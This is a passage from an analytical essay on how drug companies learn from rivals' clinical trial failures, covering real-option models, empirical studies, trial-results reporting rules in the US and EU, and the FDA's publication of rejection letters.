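Krieger treats a drug project as a real option, meaning an investment that a company can abandon partway through if prospects worsen. A rival's failure gives the company another occasion to reconsider the project.

Suppose a project costs 100 in total, and the company spends 40 of that before it can learn anything about its rival. The project has a 30% chance of success, and success pays 400. If the company had to commit to the full cost at the start, the project's expected value would be 0.3 × 400 − 100 = 20.

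Now suppose a rival is testing the same target in the same disease and has a 50% chance of failing. If the rival fails, the company's chance of success falls to 10%, but the payoff rises to 500 because there is less competition. Continuing would then bring in 50 on average and cost another 60, so the company stops and loses the 40 it has spent. If the rival does not fail, the company's chance of success rises to 50%, but the payoff falls to 380 because the company will probably have to share the market.

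| | Chance of success | Payoff | What the company does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival fails | 10% | 500 | Stops | −40 |
| Rival does not fail | 50% | 380 | Finishes | 90 |

The average of −40 and 90 is 25, so the project is worth 5 more than before. All of the gain comes from being able to stop. If the company finished regardless, it would lose an average of 50 after a rival's failure instead of 40, and the project would again be worth 20.

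Krieger assumes that a failed clinical trial will become public, so hearing nothing about a rival is encouraging, because a rival that is still going has probably not failed. In laboratory research, where failures stay secret, hearing nothing might mean that the rival has already given up. That is why it is discouraging in the models of Akcigit and Liu and of Bobtcheff and colleagues.

In the option model, a rival can make a company's project more valuable by testing the same target in a different disease, because it provides information without taking away customers. Suppose that this rival also fails half the time, that its failure would lower the company's chance of success to 12%, and that otherwise the chance would rise to 48%. With the payoff fixed at 400, the project is worth 26, compared with 20 if nobody else were working on the target. The company would still prefer to have no rival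 in its own market, since with a payoff of 500 and no competition the project would be worth 50.

Some projects are worth starting only because others are trying the same approach. If the total cost were 125 instead of 100, with 40 still due before the news, a company working alone would lose 5 on average. With the rival in the other disease, it would gain 13.5 on average. The chance to learn from one another's failures can therefore attract more companies to a single approach, including companies with weak projects.

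Krieger's data fit this prediction. Projects with more than five rivals on the same target were about 24% more likely to end in any given quarter, as one would expect if companies start riskier projects where they can count on learning from others. But fashionable targets may also be worse than they look, and the data fit both explanations. Companies with many such rivals also reacted less to a failure in a different disease. Their exit rate rose by about 16%, compared with 88% for companies with few such rivals, perhaps because they preferred to wait for the next result.

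Each company may have good reason to join a crowd like this, but together they may still test too few different ideas. Krieger suggests subsidizing unusual lines of research as a remedy. An exchange of failures will therefore shorten doomed projects but may also lead companies to start more of them.

### Studies that find little learning

Other researchers have concluded that companies make poor use of their rivals' failures. In *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues (2019) studied 1,749 drugs of biological origin that reached the market or were discontinued between 2000 and early 2015. For each drug, they counted the phase III failures that other companies had already had in the same therapeutic area, giving recent ones more weight. They expected drugs to do better when rivals had failed more often, because the company would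 have more to learn from.

Garzón-Vico and colleagues found the opposite. When rivals had unusually many late failures (one standard deviation more), the chance that a company's own project would end before reaching the market rose from 93% to 96%. A similar increase in rivals' successes lowered that chance from 95% to 92%. A company's own late failures seemed to lower it slightly, from 95% to 93%. The researchers conclude that companies notice their rivals' failures but do not study them well enough to improve their own prospects.

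That conclusion depends on treating every ended project as a bad outcome. If two companies' drugs share a hopeless target, one might hear of a rival's failure and stop in phase II, while the other ignores the news, spends another $200 million and fails in phase III. This study would count both as failed projects, although the first company learned what it should have. The increase from 93% to 96% may therefore partly reflect the response that Krieger measured, and Garzón-Vico and colleagues themselves say that a rival's failure often leads companies to end similar projects. Judging whether companies learn well would require knowing how much they spent before they stopped and whether the projects they kept did better.

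The study also counts two drugs as related whenever they are in the same therapeutic area, even if their targets differ. Krieger's results suggest that this mixes a few informative failures with many uninformative ones. A large number of past failures also partly reflects how difficult an area is. Garzón-Vico and colleagues adjust for the area's past failure rate, but Krieger reasonably argues that the timing of individual announcements is better evidence than a running total of failures.

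*Rival Signals and Project Selection* (Markou, Kavadias and Oraiopoulos, 2023) looks at responses to rivals' progress and comes closer to testing whether companies learn the right things. It examines how the 15 largest drug companies decided which drugs to move from animal tests into human trials between 1999 and 2016. A company was less likely to start trials when rivals had early-stage projects for the same disease, which signaled a crowded market, and more likely when rivals had late-stage projects, which signaled that the disease was treatable.

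They then checked which of these signals predicted success. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drug trials* (2023), an account of the research from the school where two of the three authors work, gives a sample of 9,041 projects. Of the 4,981 that entered trials, regulators had approved 340 by the end of the period, while 3,096 had failed and the rest were still going. Companies responded to what their rivals were doing in phases I and II, but this information was unrelated to whether their own drugs succeeded. A company's own drug had a better chance of approval only when a rival had successfully completed phase II in the same condition. A rival's phase II success in a different condition within the same therapeutic area did not help.

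So companies act on some signals that they would do better to ignore. A rival that enters phase I has shown only that it is willing to spend money, and its managers may know no more than anyone else. If the same holds for failures, a company should take little notice when a rival drops a drug before phase II has produced results. It should also be careful about reacting to failures in other diseases, which raised exit rates by 17–18% in Krieger's data. However, the Cambridge study compared diseases within a therapeutic area and did not look separately at drugs that share a target, so it can't show that those companies were wrong to stop.

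### Abandoning a good project

Krieger says his estimates cannot show whether the companies that stopped made wise decisions. Some surely gave up on drugs that would have worked, and in some of those cases stopping was still reasonable.

Suppose that 1,000 companies face the choice in the option example. For 500 of them the rival fails, and they stop, which saves 60 each, or 30,000 in total. At a 10% chance of success, 50 of those 500 companies had a good drug that would have earned 500, so together they give up 25,000. Stopping leaves the companies 5,000 better off, but patients lose 50 drugs. If each drug would have benefited patients by more than 100 beyond what the company could earn from it, society would have been better off had all 500 companies finished.

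The mistake is worse when a company takes one molecule's failure as evidence against the idea behind it. Krieger cites a review of 142 AstraZeneca projects, which attributed about half of the safety failures in human trials to the drug's intended target and the rest to unintended effects elsewhere in the body. Harm from unintended effects should not deter a rival whose molecule is very different. Yet the companies in Krieger's data gave more weight to a shared target than to a similar chemical structure. This would be sensible if most of the drugs failed because they did not help patients, but less so if they failed because they were toxic.

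In 2006, a phase III trial showed that Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib, on which the company had spent $800 million, increased the risk of death. According to Garzón-Vico and colleagues, AstraZeneca then ended its work on a similar drug. Roche and Merck continued theirs, and Merck slowed down to study the underlying biology. Merck's drug did not raise blood pressure as torcetrapib had, which suggests that at least one of torcetrapib's problems came from the molecule rather than the shared approach. This gave Merck a reason to keep testing the approach, though it did not show that it would help patients.

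When a drug fails, much can depend on whether rivals keep working on similar ones. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The first is from the history of statins, the widely used cholesterol drugs. The Japanese company Sankyo dropped compactin, the first statin tested in animals, because of adverse effects. Merck still saw promise in it and developed a chemically similar drug, lovastatin, which became the first approved statin in 1987. The second, more recent example is Proellex, a treatment for uterine fibroids whose trial stopped over safety concerns. Five similar drugs followed it, and one of them, Ella, reached the market and is now on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines.

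To see how common such cases are, Frankel and colleagues linked each drug to later ones with a similar molecular structure. They counted a drug as a successor only if its development began after the earlier drug had entered human trials, by which time the earlier drug's structure was public. The successors of unapproved drugs earned more than $16 billion a year, compared with about $10 billion for the successors of approved ones. An approved drug led to almost $30 million a year in revenue on average, against about $6 million for an unapproved one, but there were many more unapproved drugs.

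These totals do not prove that later companies learned from earlier failures, since similar molecules can have separate origins. The unapproved group also includes drugs that were still in development, and some successors are just new formulations of the same drug. Still, a company that avoided everything resembling a failed drug would have missed some very profitable ones.

Persistence can look wiser in hindsight than it was, because companies that were wrong to keep going have less reason to tell their story. *Naar een genuanceerder inzicht in de determinanten op bedrijfsniveau van radicale geneesmiddeleninnovaties*, a University of Antwerp thesis on drug innovation, quotes an industry participant whose company kept going after several failures and eventually succeeded. Its managers blamed the individual molecules, which often damaged the liver or caused rashes.

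A company can make this judgment much better if it knows why its rival failed. In the option example, suppose that a quarter of the rival's failures would come from flawed trials that reveal nothing about the drug, perhaps because the dose was too low. The company's chance of success should stay at 30% after a flawed trial and fall to about 3% after a sound one, which keeps the average at 10%. A company that hears only that the rival failed will always stop, but one that can also see the dose and the data will carry on after a flawed trial, because it can expect a return of 150 from spending the remaining 60. This raises the value of the project from 25 to about 36, a gain of 11, compared with the gain of 5 from knowing only that the rival failed.

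Companies often have to decide without that knowledge. In Krieger's data, rivals' whole reaction to the failure of a drug for the same disease and target came within six months of the announcement. But detailed results can take years to appear in a journal, if the company publishes them at all.

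## Public registries and mandatory results reporting

US law requires companies to post summary results of most trials from phase II onward by a set deadline, even if no journal publishes them. The results go on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The requirement comes from section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, and the detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR Part 11).

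For its first ten years, the law did not cover most of the failures that rivals would want to know about. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies had to report results only for drugs the FDA had already approved or later approved, so a new drug that failed and never reached the market was exempt. A regulation called the Final Rule ended this exemption for trials completed on or after January 18, 2017.

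### One trial on ClinicalTrials.gov

A company that tests its enzyme drug in a phase II trial at several US hospitals must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry names the drug and the disease, and gives the design, planned number of patients and expected completion date. It also lists each outcome the researchers will measure, with the method and timing. A rival can read all of this while the trial is running, so it knows roughly when to expect an answer.

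The company must submit its results, good or bad, within one year of the primary completion date, which is the day the researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome.

If the FDA has not approved the drug for any use, the company can postpone the deadline by up to two years, in this case to March 2030. To do so, it must certify that it intends to continue developing the drug and may seek approval. A company that has given up on the drug can't honestly certify this, but one that is still deciding can. Companies can also ask for an extension for other good reasons.

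Once the company submits its results, staff at the National Library of Medicine, which is part of the NIH, check them for obvious errors, gaps and inconsistencies, and the library then posts the record. The staff do not check whether the results are true, which remains the company's responsibility.

According to Wang (2024), in *Learning from Failure*, a record contains the number of patients who started and finished the trial, their characteristics at the start, the results for the primary and secondary outcomes, and the adverse events. The company must also upload the full protocol and statistical analysis plan. The protocol may be the most useful part for a rival, because it gives the dose and the type of patient. Together with the results, it helps the rival judge whether the trial was large enough to detect a benefit, and so whether the result was negative or merely null.

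The public record still leaves out much of what a rival would need. A company that stops a trial early may give the reason in a few words or, as in many of the brain cancer and chronic pain trials mentioned earlier, not at all. The record gives totals and averages for each group of patients but no data on individual patients, so a rival can't look for a subgroup that the drug helped. It also leaves out the company's laboratory and animal experiments, and without these a rival often can't tell whether the drug failed because of the idea behind it or because of the particular molecule.

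Most phase I trials are missing too, because the law exempts them. Cunningham and colleagues found public results for 21% of the industry's phase I trials, 71% of its phase II trials and 80% of its phase III trials. At Chancellor's success rates, only 401 of every 933 failures happen in phase II or III. Since 2017, about three quarters of unsuccessful phase II trials have had public results within two years. If that share applies to all 401 failures, rivals can see results for about 300 of them, or roughly a third of all clinical failures.

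Even those results may come too late to save a rival much money. At Krieger's low estimate of $1.3 million a quarter for a phase II trial, a rival that continued its own trial for a year while waiting for the details would spend about $5 million. If the company also used the two-year delay, the rival could complete a typical phase II trial before the results appeared. The registry is therefore more useful for learning why a trial failed than for first learning that it did.

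### Compliance in the United States

Many organizations miss the deadline. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the registry. On March 30, 2026, it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials and asked them to comply voluntarily. The average was fewer than 1.5 trials per recipient, so the problem is spread across many companies and researchers. Some recipients may have submitted results that had not yet passed the library's review.

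The 29.6% is hard to compare with other figures because, as the law firm King & Spalding points out, the FDA did not say which years it examined or how many of the trials tested medical devices rather than drugs. An older figure is similar, though. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, cites a 2020 analysis in *Science* of about 4,700 trials, of which fewer than half had results reported on time and 31.6% had none reported.

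Results can go missing because of administrative problems as well as secrecy. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, a guide for companies and hospitals, lists slow data cleaning, poor tracking of deadlines and late paperwork from trial sites among the common problems.

The FDA can punish organizations that don't report, but it rarely goes beyond a warning. It first sends a preliminary notice. If it then concludes that the organization has broken the law, it issues a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the organization 30 days to fix the problem before the agency can fine it. The 2007 law allowed fines of $10,000 a day and let the NIH withhold grants.

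In July 2026, the table of enforcement actions on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight formal notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that the agency sent two more in October, to Duchesnay and Addex. The FDA has therefore sent at least ten notices in five and a half years, while one round of reminders covered more than 3,000 trials. The recipients of the notices include small companies, a foundation and individual doctors, but none of the largest drug companies.

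Even so, reporting improved after the Final Rule. Cunningham and colleagues found that the share of industry phase II trials with public results within two years rose from 68% for trials completed in 2010–16 to 78% for those completed in 2017–19. For unsuccessful trials, including inconclusive and terminated ones, it rose from 60% to 75%. Many of the results from unsuccessful trials appeared around the one-year deadline, which suggests that the rule caused the increase. Many companies seem to follow a clear rule even when they are very unlikely to be fined.

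### Compliance in Europe

The European Union has a similar law, the Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since 2022. Article 37 requires a trial's sponsor, the company or university responsible for it, to submit a summary of the results and a version for laypeople, normally within a year of the trial's end. Both go into the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), a public registry. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the registry, but national authorities supervise the trials and enforce the law.

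In May 2026, TranspariMED's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* described a study of the first 234 trials with results due on the registry. Sponsors had published no substantive results for 98 of them and had published late for another 20. TranspariMED, which campaigns for the reporting of trial results, then joined other health groups in pressing the European Medicines Agency to act. The agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), a letter of July 2, listed email reminders to sponsors, better tools for national authorities to track late results, and regular public figures on reporting.

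In September, the European Medicines Agency published its first figures on missing trial results. Fewer than 10% of trials with results due are missing them, according to *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026). Bruckner writes for TranspariMED and has often criticized regulators, which makes this favorable account more credible.

However, reporting has probably improved less than a comparison with the May study suggests. That study counted only documents with substantive results, and regulators do not appear to check what sponsors upload. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes summaries with no participant numbers, no data on the main outcome, or data blacked out by the sponsor. A rival would learn no more from these than from a missing report. The agency also knows which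 sponsors have received extensions, while outside researchers may count those sponsors' trials as late.

Enforcement is as light as in the United States. Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight* reports that no sponsor has faced a sanction for failing to report on the new registry. National laws differ. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, described an older survey that found maximum fines of €25,000 to €50,000 in most of the countries that had set one, and up to €250,000 in Belgium. Bruckner notes that sponsors who ignore the agency's automatic reminders do not seem to get formal warning letters.

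Outsiders have had to work out which organizations comply with reporting rules. A team in Poland is building a dashboard that shows each sponsor's record in Europe. In the United States, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science ranks sponsors in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* because, it says, the FDA does not track compliance publicly.

### Doctors, patients and rivals

The US registry seems to be meant mainly for doctors and patients, so it may be unfair to judge it by what drug companies learn from it. The FDA's announcement of its March letters mentions doctors who must decide what to prescribe, patients and other researchers, but not competing developers. The exemptions in the US law also fit that purpose, since no doctor can prescribe a drug that has only passed phase I, and results for an unapproved drug are less urgent for patients who can't buy it. But the exemptions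 cover the stages at which a rival could save the most by stopping.

Still, regulators hope to prevent some duplicated work. In its July letter, the European Medicines Agency says that it publishes clinical data from applications for approval partly to help researchers "avoid duplication of clinical trials". These data come from the much larger files that companies submit when they want to sell a drug, so they do not cover drugs that fail before that point.

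Companies also behave as if their rivals read the registry. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) compared more than 147,000 phase II and III trials run by companies and public bodies, and found that companies in more competitive markets were less likely to disclose results. The later journal version, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that the approval of a competitor's drug makes a company 13% less likely to report its own results. Kao attributes this to companies wanting to keep knowledge from competitors. Some companies may also drop a project once a competitor has won approval, and then have little reason to write up the trial.

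One company's openness doesn't seem to encourage others. *Do Firms Respond to Peer Disclosures?* examined 5,035 trials by US drug companies between 2007 and 2014. It found that companies were less likely to post results if others had already done so for the same medical condition, and more often late when they did post. The likely reason is again that companies don't want to help competitors. This is a bad sign for any exchange that relies on companies to reciprocate.

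Competition can also affect the quality of what companies report. Informa Connect, a conference organizer, describes research by a Dutch and British team that found competition made companies report sooner on average, contrary to Kao's finding. The team also found that competition made companies change their trials' stated objectives more. Such a change can make a failed trial look successful, but rivals can check for it because the registry keeps earlier versions of each entry.

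### Rivals' projects after the 2007 law

Krieger's data showed that companies react to news of a rival's failure. A few studies have examined whether detailed results also change their plans. *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?* (Capkun, Lou and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study of 5,035 trials, found that companies were more likely to abandon an ongoing trial when more of their peers had disclosed results of closely related trials.

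*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) looked for an effect of the 2007 law itself, using data on 6,537 new-drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. It counted a project as suspended if the company announced it or if there had been no news of progress for several years. On average, companies suspended 11% of projects a year. After adjustment for differences between projects, companies and diseases, the rate was 4.7 percentage points higher after the law than before.

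A before-and-after comparison could also reflect the effects of the 2008 financial crisis, so Hsu and colleagues compared diseases too. In 2004, leading medical journals had announced that they would publish only trials entered in a public registry. Academics need to publish, so Hsu's team assumed that many academic trials were already public by 2007. If so, the law should have made the most difference in diseases where companies ran nearly all the trials.

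This comparison gives a much smaller effect. Where the industry's share of trials was 20 percentage points higher, the law raised the suspension rate by about half a percentage point a year. It also reduced the number of new phase II and III projects by 6.5%.

Hsu and colleagues think companies suspended more projects because they learned from one another's failures. Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend a project when several rivals had suspended theirs for the same disease, as one would expect if less competition made continuing more attractive. After the law, this pattern reversed. The change was concentrated among companies whose own drugs had made little recent progress, presumably because they had the most to learn. It was also larger among companies that had trouble raising money.

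But there are good reasons to doubt that posted results caused the change. The 2007 law did not require results for drugs that never won approval, so companies could still hide most of the relevant failures. The effect also appears as early as 2008, when few of the required results can have been public. And academic trials were probably not as open as the comparison assumes. Cunningham and colleagues found that in 2010–16 only about 20% of phase II trials outside the industry had public results within two years, a far smaller share than in the industry. Companies may instead have responded to the fuller registration of trials, which the law also required, or to something else that set these diseases apart.

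Hsu and colleagues also try to estimate the effect on public health. They calculate that the slower growth in drug projects led to the loss of 7.6 million years of healthy life, but also that drugs became safer, which reduced the burden of disease by a similar proportion. Both estimates come from comparing groups of diseases that differ in many other ways. Since a new drug takes more than a decade to develop, a change in the number of projects after 2007 would also have had little time to affect patients' health.

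### Slower trials after the 2017 rule

The Final Rule is a better test because it covered drugs that failed. Cunningham and colleagues compared industry trials before and after it.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successful phase II trials with public results within two years | 85% | 92% |
| Unsuccessful phase II trials with public results within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a phase II trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |
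| Phase I trials followed by another trial of the drug within a year | almost 70% | less than 50% |
| Active sites two years into a phase II cancer trial | about 8 | fewer than 4 |

Companies reported more of their failures, but their trials also became slower and smaller. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that many companies were waiting to see their rivals' results before spending more money.

The project in the earlier option example, which costs 100 and has a 30% chance of paying 400, shows why a company might wait. Starting it now is worth 20. Suppose a rival is already testing the same target in another disease, also with a 30% chance of success. If the rival succeeds, the company's own chance rises to 50% and its project is worth 100. If the rival fails, the company's chance falls to about 21% and it won't start. Waiting for the rival's result is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, compared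 with 20 for starting now.

Waiting also has a cost, because the company loses time on its patent and patients get the drug later. If the delay takes away a quarter of the project's value, the best choice depends on how likely the rival is to publish:

- With a 40% chance of seeing the result, waiting is worth 0.75 × (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20) = 18, so the company starts now.
- With an 80% chance, waiting is worth 0.75 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20) = 21, so the company waits.

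Here, the prospect of news is a reason to delay starting a project, whereas in Krieger's option model it made starting more attractive. Some of this delay is useful because it prevents trials that would have failed. But Cunningham and colleagues show that full disclosure can leave society worse off if patients would have gained a lot from getting a successful drug earlier.

The slowdown may have causes other than the rule. Trials may have become longer because their designs became more complicated, for example, and some of the change began in 2015 and 2016, before the rule took effect. Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies already knew about the rule by then, since the government had announced it in 2014. They also found a similar pattern when they excluded data from after March 2020, so the pandemic does not explain the slowdown.

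Reporting rose even more among trials outside the industry, from about 20% to about 60% within two years, yet those trials slowed down little or not at all. This suggests that the paperwork did not cause the slowdown in industry trials. The comparison doesn't rule out a cause that affected only companies.

The most direct evidence comes from cancer trials of drugs that work in similar ways. If companies were waiting for rivals' results, they should have slowed down most when several related trials had finished but not yet reported. After 2017 they did, and were slower both to complete trials and to run them at many sites. Before 2017, the number of unreported trials made little difference. Competition for the same patients could also slow trials of a popular type of drug, but the pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for how many related trials others had started and completed. Waiting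 for rivals' results therefore probably explains at least part of the slowdown.

### More trials, but of older drugs

Wang studied the same rule and found that research increased. She compared medical conditions for which few trials had reported results before 2017 with conditions for which many had. The rule should have revealed more new information about the first group. New trials in the first group rose by 11.9% relative to the second, starting about a year after the rule took effect.

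Wang's increase and the drop in new projects that Hsu and colleagues found can both be true, because Hsu and colleagues counted only companies' new-drug projects, whereas Wang counted all kinds of trials. The increase came from trials of existing drugs. For drugs that nobody had tested before, Wang found no significant change, and the estimate was slightly negative. Companies and universities could also start more trials while each trial takes longer, as Cunningham and colleagues found.

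Wang also compared the wording of trial summaries. After the rule, summaries of new trials became more similar to those of other organizations' earlier trials for the same condition if the earlier trials had posted results, but hardly more similar if they had not. The increase in trials was largest in conditions where an organization had little previous experience. Both findings suggest that researchers were learning from the posted results, but they do not show that researchers avoided repeating failures, since some may have copied a design that would fail again.

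There is some evidence that organizations avoided trials whose results they would have to publish. Wang divided sponsors by how many covered trials they had started before the government issued the rule. Those with many such trials had more to lose from disclosure, and afterward they started fewer covered trials than the others did. The total number of trials they started did not differ, so they seem to have shifted toward research that the rule does not cover, such as phase I trials. However, these sponsors tend to be large, and large organizations may have changed their plans for other reasons. Wang's comparison also doesn't show whether the trials they avoided were riskier than the ones they ran.

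## Publishing the regulator's reasons for rejection

A registry record gives a trial's results but not the regulator's opinion of them. When the FDA finishes reviewing a drug application and decides not to approve it in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter lists the deficiencies the FDA found and may recommend ways to fix them.

Suppose the FDA rejects the enzyme drug after two phase III trials, one successful and one not. Rivals can find both results on the registry. In its press release, the company says only that the FDA wants more data. In the letter, the FDA objects that the successful trial measured a chemical in the blood rather than anything patients would notice, and asks for a new trial that measures symptoms. A rival about to start its own phase III trial with the same blood test would want to know about this objection before enrolling anyone.

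By Chancellor's figures, fewer than 1% of clinical failures happen this late. But they come after the most expensive trials, and a company can sometimes use the FDA's objections to design a better trial of a quite different drug.

### What companies leave out

FDA researchers could read the letters while they were still confidential. Their paper, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), split 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 into separate statements and checked which of these also appeared in the companies' press releases.

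| What the FDA wrote | How often | How often the press release had it too |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason for not approving the drug | 687 statements | 93 (14%) |
| Problems with efficacy | 191 statements | 30 (16%) |
| Problems with safety | 150 statements | 22 (15%) |
| A call for a new safety or efficacy trial | 32 letters | 19 (59%) |
| More deaths among treated patients | 7 letters | 1 (14%) |

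Companies issued no press release about 11 of the 61 FDA rejection letters, and their releases about another 13 matched nothing in the letters. A rival who relied on press releases would have learned none of the FDA's reasons for those 24 rejections, or 39% of the total.

In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, an article on a blog by lawyers who specialize in FDA matters, Karst and Torrente (2015) called these statistics largely uninformative. They pointed out that the researchers had not checked which of the 687 reasons would matter to investors, or how many of the companies had to report to the US securities regulator. This is a fair criticism of the 14% figure, since a company can reasonably leave minor complaints out of a press release. It is much weaker for the 13 calls for a new trial and the six reports of extra deaths that companies left out. Some of those deaths may have been due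 to chance, but rivals with similar drugs would still have wanted to know about them, as the lorcainide case showed.

Companies disclose even less when the FDA rejects an application without a full review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* found that applicants said nothing publicly about 84.5% of these refusals and disclosed only 5.4% of the FDA's reasons.

### The letter about elamipretide

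One of the letters now in openFDA, the agency's online database, concerns elamipretide, Stealth BioTherapeutics' drug for Barth syndrome, a very rare genetic disorder. Good Science Project's *FDA and Improved Transparency* discusses the ten-page letter in some detail.

Stealth had compared elamipretide with a placebo in a randomized trial, and the FDA pointed to p-values of 0.97 and 0.89. If the drug had no effect, differences at least as large as those in the trial would turn up 97% and 89% of the time, so the trial gave almost no evidence that it works. This did not prove the drug ineffective, because trials in very rare diseases are usually small and can easily miss a real effect.

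Stealth also submitted a study that compared treated patients with untreated patients from outside the study. The FDA doubted that the two groups were similar enough to compare. It also criticized the company's use of propensity scores, a statistical method for making such groups more alike.

The FDA had already posted more than 200 pages about elamipretide for a meeting of its outside advisers, so a rival could learn the drug's results without the letter. The letter added the FDA's verdict on the evidence, which would be useful to any company planning to compare its treated patients with patients from outside the trial, even in another disease.

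The rejection of elamipretide would have been a poor reason to give up on a similar drug, because the FDA soon afterward granted elamipretide accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market on less complete evidence than usual.

Adam Kroetsch's *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* describes rejections as failed predictions. Companies rarely submit a drug they expect the FDA to turn down, so a rejection usually means the company misjudged what the agency would accept. The FDA publishes general guidance, but Kroetsch argues that it mostly sets standards one application at a time, much as courts make case law. Rejection letters can therefore help companies avoid repeating a study that the FDA will not accept, but they are a less direct guide to whether a biological idea is wrong.

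Publication may also have made press releases more candid. In February 2026 the biotech company Disc announced that the FDA had rejected bitopertin, its drug for a rare blood disorder, and published the rejection letter with the announcement. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that biotech companies had not usually done this. The law firm Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns that investors who sue can now compare a company's statements with the FDA's own words, which gives companies a legal reason to be careful. Companies may still dispute what the FDA writes. When the FDA published its rejection of Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, Capricor complained that it had received no warning and that the agency had misinterpreted its data.

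### A policy that keeps stopping and starting

For decades the FDA released a rejection letter only if the drug later won approval. In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing every letter when the agency sent it, but the FDA did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who later ran the agency, also favored publication at first. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes Gottlieb as saying he dropped the idea less because of the industry's objections than because of the number of staff needed to black out confidential passages.

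On July 10, 2025, under Commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters, all for drugs it had since approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that the vast majority were already public in the drugs' approval files.

The next batch, in September, contained much more new information. The FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly. By April 2026 the database held 127 letters about unapproved applications. Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices* reports that the law firm Covington & Burling checked how much of this was already public. It found that at least 61 of the 127 rejections had been secret from rivals and the public until the FDA published the letters, and that in at least 36 cases the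 application had been secret too. Covington was arguing against publication, but another law firm, Hogan Lovells, had also found about two dozen previously unknown applications, which it reported in *(Update) FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics*.

Covington made its count for a citizen petition, a formal request to the FDA, which it filed on April 20, 2026 for a drug company it did not name. The FDA then stopped posting letters, though the public did not find out until July 8, when a government spokesperson confirmed the pause to reporters. On July 10 the agency posted 14 more, according to Fierce Biotech (2026), going back to April 23. (BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) counted 16.)

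After Makary left in May, the FDA continued to support the policy publicly. Its October 2 roadmap, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), put the letters first and committed the agency to being as open as possible about the scientific basis for its decisions. On November 12, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA appeared to have paused publication of the letters for a second time. In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether the FDA would publish new letters, so a company that received one could not tell whether its rivals would ever read it.

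### Whether the FDA may publish

The FDA's regulations forbid it from revealing that an application exists before it approves the drug, unless the application is already public. The 36 unknown applications are therefore the strongest point in the petition, which *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) describes in detail.

Covington also argues that the letters contain confidential commercial information, which federal law protects along with trade secrets. It says this category includes information that a company customarily keeps private, and even the FDA's own criticisms, because they are so closely tied to what the company submitted. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) points out that companies also submitted their data under assurances of confidentiality.

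Covington says that the FDA violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions. According to the firm, the agency reversed a decades-old position without admitting the change, explaining it properly or considering the companies that had relied on the old position. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter who used to work at the FDA, adds that the agency should have asked for public comment first.

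On the database's home page, FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, the agency cites the Freedom of Information Act, federal drug law and its own disclosure rules as its authority to publish, and says it first removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Good Science Project, whose author had urged Makary to release the letters, argues that the petition's examples of leaked secrets are weak. One is the elamipretide letter, but the fact that a p-value of 0.97 is a bad sign is not a trade secret.

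That reply works for much of what the letters contain, but it doesn't answer the objection about unknown applications. The FDA researchers who made the 2015 comparison wrote that publication by the agency would probably require new regulations. The FDA now plans such a rule. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the rule would end the "longstanding presumption" that the mere existence of an application is confidential. By planning to end the presumption, the FDA comes close to conceding that it still holds. The FDA aimed to propose the rule in October 2026, but agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years.

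In April 2026 the agency also asked Congress for explicit authority to disclose the deficiencies it finds in safety and efficacy data. Amanda Conti, an analyst at the research firm AgencyIQ, said one could read the request as a sign that the FDA doubts its current authority to disclose them.

### Free riding and frankness

The FDA and Covington agree that publishing the letters helps competitors. The FDA wants drug developers to "avoid blind alleys", while Covington objects that a letter gives rivals a "roadmap" that spares them the trial and error the applicant paid for.

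Covington and the FDA can both be right. In the earlier example, telling firm B about a dead end for free left the two firms better off in total but firm A worse off. Covington is concerned with A's loss and the FDA with the total. The total could still fall in the long run if A's loss discouraged companies from going first, or if rivals delayed their own trials until they had seen the first company's letter, as many seem to have waited for rivals' results after 2017.

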